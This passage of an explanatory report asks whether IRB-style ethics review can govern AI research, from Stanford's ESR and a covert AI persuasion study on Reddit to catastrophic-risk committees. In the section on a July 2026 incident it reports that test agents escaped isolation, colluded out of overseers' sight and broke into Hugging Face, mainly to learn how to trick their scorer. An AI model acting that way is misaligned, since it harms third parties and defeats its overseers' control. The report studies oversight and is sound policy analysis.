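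In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large grants and ten of the 35 small "seed" grants (39 percent of the total), and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is the most solid result because it comes from the written statements and comments and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the process, but it doesn't measure how serious the new issues were.

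The remedies varied in strength. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, which constrains the product. Another team was working on noninvasive ways to sense stress at work. In its statement, the team warned that oppressive employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, but it promised only to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and further exchanges, the team promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this promise, which is a weaker remedy because employers could buy such a sensor without reading the papers.

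Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37 percent of those whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if required. Fifty-eight percent of respondents (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent) felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The effect so far appeared smaller in the interviews, where four of 16 interviewees could name a concrete change, including one whose team was considering rebuilding its research question around privacy. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work.

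Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. They had no measure of researchers' attitudes before the review and no control group of similar projects that skipped it. A few participants had chosen the grant program partly because it included the ESR. The scheme ran at one university, and its designers also evaluated it, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Most respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits the researchers but may not benefit society.

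The ESR has since grown, and had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI. Bias came up in 80 percent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR's template, they realized that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

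That case suggests that a short form can make researchers notice a serious danger they might otherwise have missed. But the ESR's figures cover only the concerns people raised and what researchers thought of the process, not how much harm was avoided. They support the claim that a university can review AI research for social harm quickly and without much resentment, but it is unknown whether the reviews have made society any safer.

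NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had tried a lighter approach in 2020, when it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. Authors wrote the statement after finishing the research, when they could do little about a badly chosen dataset except disclose it. Bernstein and colleagues put their review at the funding stage for this reason. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which has questions about matters such as reproducibility and about whether authors have discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors may answer no and explain why. One advantage of a conference over a university grant program is that it also reaches company researchers who want to publish there.

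### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The ESR can withhold funding. The ethics committee that reviewed a University of Zurich experiment on AI persuasion had less power, and the researchers went ahead without following its advice.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to post in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder counted 1,783 AI-written comments, some of which used fake identities and made-up personal stories. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a second AI model to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The users did not know they were in an experiment until the forum's moderators told them in April 2025, after it was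 over.

A university spokesperson told 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the ethics committee had warned the researchers the study would be "exceptionally challenging". The committee had recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its decisions were "not legally binding", and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers had not followed the recommendations. In their own summary of the study, the researchers still said that the committee had approved it.

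The university formally warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began. An official named Blonski told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible violations of data protection law, particularly the profiling of users, but first had to decide whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

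The committee showed good foresight but had too little authority. An American board with jurisdiction over the study could have made its changes a condition of approval. We can't tell from one case how often researchers ignore advisory committees. The case also concerns the traditional subject of ethics review, how researchers treat the people they study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst makes the traditional objection that participants must be told about a study's risks even when those are low. A committee with full powers over consent could have protected the forum's users without addressing what others might do with a proven method of covert persuasion.

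### The WHO's case for sharing oversight

The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) is the fullest official assessment of whether ethics committees can handle AI. It covers studies that use AI to analyze health data, studies that use AI as a research tool, and tests of medical AI itself. It concludes that the committees remain indispensable but work in ways that do not suit this research.

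One reason is that committees review a plan before the work starts, but problems such as bias often appear late in a project or once people are using the product. Committees are supposed to keep checking on studies under way but often lack the resources. The delay matters more in AI than in drug development, because a company can turn published AI research into a commercial product in as little as 12 months.

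WHO's complaint that review comes too early is compatible with Stanford's decision to review projects before releasing the money, because different problems become visible at different times. A reviewer who sees a proposal can ask for more varied training data while the team can still collect it, but only later testing will show whether the finished tool works worse for some patients. In the Minnesota drug trial, the warning signs before Dan Markingson's death also appeared after the board had approved the study.

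WHO also finds that many committees lack the technical knowledge to assess AI studies, suitable training, and money to consult outside experts. Many members are volunteers, and there may be more studies than they can read properly. WHO warns that review can then become a box-ticking exercise. It doubts that a wider mandate would help, because AI lets researchers produce studies so fast that the extra work could overwhelm the committees.

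It would rather spread the work among bodies that already have some hold over researchers:

- **Funders** could write ethical requirements into grant agreements and pay for the expertise needed to meet them. WHO cites Stanford's ESR as one way to get researchers to reflect on wider effects.
- **Data-access committees**, which decide who may use a collection of health data, could become the main check on studies that are exempt from ordinary ethics review.
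- **Journals and conferences** could require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.
- **Regulators** could check, before approving a product, that its developers had dealt with the risks an ethics committee identified.

New Zealand's national health service set up a group that reviews requests to use public health data for AI and proposals to introduce AI tools. After the country legalized assisted dying for people likely to die within six months, there was interest in an algorithm that could help identify them. The group found that the algorithm was feasible and might be accurate, but worried about who would see its predictions and whether doctors would come to rely on them without realizing it. An ethics committee reviewing only the research to build the algorithm might not have considered those questions.

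WHO's plan rests on expert judgment and examples like this one, and nobody has tested it as a whole. WHO lists weaknesses in most of the bodies it would rely on. Data-access committees can miss harms to groups, journals apply conflicting standards, and many countries have no regulator able to oversee this research. Dividing the job also makes it easier for each body to assume that another has done the checking. WHO wants every party to have a distinct role, but it leaves each country to decide much of how to divide the work.

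The plan is weakest for private companies. WHO says they might not submit their research to an ethics committee because they are not used to doing so, want to protect their intellectual property, or are doing work that does not count as research on humans. Some use their own committees or pay commercial ones, which WHO says can be a poor substitute. Microsoft's internal research ethics program, which began in 2013, does consider effects on communities and societies, and Stanford drew on it in designing the ESR. But a company can close its own program, and WHO notes that many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams or given them lower priority in recent years.

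A company that pays for its own research, uses its own data and does not publish does not need an outside funder, a data-access committee or a journal. That leaves only the regulator to review the work, and it may see the work only when the company seeks approval for a medical product. WHO suggests that governments could also use data protection law to deny the usual research exemptions to commercial projects that use non-anonymized health data, and send those projects to an ethics committee. Some companies that now avoid review would then face it, but a company that trained its model on anonymized records or public posts would not.

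## Whether committee approval could address catastrophic AI risk

Nobody has tested an IRB-style committee on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of harm to very large numbers of people, most of whom have no part in the research. The evidence consists of arguments, analogies with other committees and a serious incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on hospital boards, and none of it can show that a committee would prevent a disaster.

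### Two designs

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is the more detailed of two proposals. It takes some features from IRBs, including a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report and a public registry of projects. But its main model is the biosafety committee, which reviews work with altered DNA and dangerous organisms. Biosafety rules sort organisms into four risk groups, and the riskier groups get closer review.

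Jordan drafts four similar groups for AI. Software that adjusts a video game to its player is in group 1, and a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control is in group 4. A local committee would review projects in the lower groups on its own, and a federal committee would also review the most worrying projects. Neither committee would rule on whether AI research is worthwhile in general, which offers some protection against mission creep.

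The second proposal, in Sahoo, Jain and colleagues' *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), is for universities, funders and others to set up committees that can veto the transfer or deployment of AI research, chiefly to keep it out of weapons and mass surveillance. The paper cites IRBs as proof that a binding veto can work, but criticizes them for ignoring harm to anyone outside the study.

| IRB feature | Jordan's committee | Sahoo and colleagues' veto |
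|---|---|---|
| Approval before research starts | Kept, except for the lowest-risk work | Dropped; the veto covers later transfer and use |
| Consent of the people at risk | Left to IRBs, where a project has human participants | Replaced by votes for affected communities |
| Attention only to participants | Dropped | Dropped |
| Members from outside | At least one of seven or more | Two community members of eight, in a sample charter |

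Both designs have problems. A biosafety committee usually knows which organism it is dealing with, but an AI experiment may be meant to find out what the system can do, so reviewers would have to guess the system's risk group. The federal panel that Jordan takes as a model used to hold public hearings on individual projects, but the government gave it a broader discussion role in April 2019, six months before Jordan's report.

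Sahoo and colleagues support their veto with a toy model in which responsibility decreases as more people share a decision. With six people and the default settings, about 13 percent of responsibility remains enforceable. The figure is 100 percent with a veto only because they set it to that value. They also write that IRBs have "demonstrably" reduced harm, although GAO found no validated measure of how well boards protect people. They promise to leave publication alone, but one of their sample grant conditions requires review before publication, so the proposal already goes beyond its stated scope.

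### When delay is worth its cost

Critics of IRBs compare the deaths that delay causes with the deaths that boards prevent. The same comparison works for AI. Suppose a project has probability p₀ of causing a catastrophe without review and p₁ with it. The catastrophe would do harm H, and review costs C, which includes postponed benefits as well as paperwork. The expected loss is p₀H without review and p₁H + C with it, so review pays when

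(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

So the fall in probability has to exceed C/H. The table shows this threshold for some illustrative cases. The middle column uses the 6,600 deaths that critics attribute to delay in the ISIS-2 heart trial.

| Deaths if the worst happens | Delay costs 100 lives | Delay costs 6,600 lives | Delay costs 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 10 |
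| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the top row, even a committee that prevented every disaster would save only ten lives, which cannot justify a harmful delay. Critics correctly make this argument about low-risk studies. In the bottom row, a small improvement in safety would justify such a delay.

Whether committee approval would save lives overall depends almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people and the delay caused by review would lead to 6,600 deaths. If the project has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and review reduces that chance by a tenth, review saves 100,000 lives on average, about 15 times the number lost to the delay. If the chance is one in a million, review saves ten lives on average, and the delay causes 660 times as many deaths. There is no record of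 past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance, and assuming a large enough death toll will make almost any committee seem justified. Supporters of review therefore need some separate reason to think that reviewers would notice the danger. Review could even raise the risk if it delayed a careful developer while a careless one went ahead.

C also has to include the delay to every harmless project that goes through the same process. That delay is a good reason to sort projects by risk first, as Jordan suggests. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days but give no data to support that estimate.

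OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives better evidence of what a pause involves. The company describes stopping reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI gave no dollar figure, so this evidence can't be used to set a value for C, but it does show that a leading developer can survive a delay as long as many IRB reviews take.

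### Choosing a lenient board

Hospital boards that disagree about the same protocol mostly waste researchers' time. With catastrophic risk, disagreement could defeat the purpose of review, because a developer could look for the most lenient board. If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous project, and the boards judge independently, a developer that applies to three has about a 70 percent chance of approval from at least one.

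Jordan hopes that clear risk groups would reduce such disagreement. A single national committee would remove the choice of board, but every project would then depend on that committee's judgment.

Developers already differ over when to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that may require one. Both companies may be right about their own models, but outsiders can't check without a common standard.

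### Consent and risks that add up

IRB review relies on researchers being able to identify the people at risk and ask for their consent. If an AI project could harm millions of people, its developer cannot ask them all, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person stop the project. Boards can waive consent for minimal-risk studies, but that waiver would not cover a project this dangerous.

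Review also loses a safeguard when the people at risk haven't consented. A patient can refuse to join a trial or drop out, even if the board was wrong to approve it. Someone who might die in an AI-enabled attack can't opt out, so the committee's mistakes matter more. Sahoo and colleagues would give affected communities votes on the committee. That may bring in knowledge that engineers lack, but two community members can't consent on behalf of a population. A legislature has a better claim to decide what risks a country should run, though it has no authority over people abroad.

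The other mismatch is that IRBs judge one study at a time. Suppose a board approves any project with no more than a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster. If 1,000 independent projects each carry exactly that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5 percent

The board could assess every project correctly and still permit a total risk that few people would accept. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, it would have to limit each project's risk to about one in 100,000, and it would need to know how many other projects there were. IRBs have no limit on total risk. Jordan's public registry could provide the number of projects, but somebody would still have to set the limit and divide it among competing developers.

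Real projects are not independent. If they share a flaw, disasters will tend to happen together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than the 9.5 percent for independent projects but makes the worst outcome worse. Projects can also interact, so two systems can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A committee that reviews one proposal at a time will have trouble spotting such interactions.

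### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models broke into parts of its research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

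Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarizes the results under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in isolation, had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so a future committee can't learn from it which precautions would have been enough.

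An IRB would almost certainly have had no jurisdiction, because this was a private company's own test and had no human subjects. Hugging Face's staff and users bore the consequences, but they were not research subjects.

Sahoo and colleagues' veto would not have applied either, because the agents escaped during a test, before any transfer or deployment. Jordan's committee would have had jurisdiction, but it might have put the test in too low a category, because her scheme treats work on contained systems more lightly and OpenAI thought these systems were contained. A committee with security experts might have asked for proof of containment, but a less expert one would probably have accepted the developer's description, just as an IRB relies on what a researcher writes in a protocol.

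Some newer laws cover AI models directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

### OpenAI's own reviews

OpenAI has since described a process that looks more like an IRB's. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also monitors all use of its frontier models in research and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

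Like an IRB, OpenAI requires approval in advance, monitors the work once it is under way and can suspend it. OpenAI monitors much more closely than a hospital board does.

It was tested in practice on September 20, when an agent in training got limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The 35-second limit starts when somebody gives the order, so it can't shorten the time people take to decide.

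The group of leaders that advises OpenAI's management on safeguards is much less independent than an IRB, whose refusals a university can't overrule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy that the company has been rewriting, let this internal group recommend safeguards, but top management could reject them. A board committee oversaw management's decisions. The November document includes the same internal group and board committee.

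The company also controls how it organizes its reviewers. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety.

Reviewers who work for an AI developer may be biased toward approval, the opposite of the bias toward refusal that critics attribute to IRBs' fear of blame. The developer earns money from approval and loses ground to competitors with every delay, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

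OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since the company accepted real costs. Both pauses came after a breach, though the August one also responded to early signs that an upcoming model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Fear of blame seems to restrain a developer once something has visibly gone wrong, but it is less clear that it would do so before a first disaster.

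METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR concedes in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it would give a review committee the evidence IRBs have mostly lacked about which precautions work.

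### Who has to prove what

An IRB puts the burden of proof on the researcher, who can't start until the board is satisfied. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, that would put the burden on the government. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

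Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, replies that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and would arguably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

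The best case for Anthropic's approach starts from the record of IRBs, which can delay research without having to prove anything, whereas a court has to hear both sides and give reasons. A developer also can't prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm. Even OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

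False alarms are another problem. Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and reviewers stop 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 models, they would stop 90 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones, so about 98 percent of their refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes might still be worth making under the break-even condition, but the government would be stopping a lot of useful work based on a guess about H.

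The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence and everyone else bears much of the risk. The government cannot easily show a court what a model can do, because the developer holds the model, the test results and the records of its behavior. The draft lets a model go ahead when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, and if it is, the mistake may be impossible to undo. A wrongly delayed model can still be released later, though the people it would have helped in the meantime lose that benefit.

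The imminence requirement makes this worse, because by the time a risk is both large enough and close enough to satisfy a judge, there may be little time left to prevent the harm. The reports on the Hugging Face attack describe no harm close to 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the draft would probably have given the government no grounds to act on what OpenAI called a warning shot.

Much would depend on the independent evaluators, who under the draft would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could choose one with a reputation for leniency. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and the government would then have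 to go to court. By comparison, the agent activity that METR examined in July took place almost entirely within one week.
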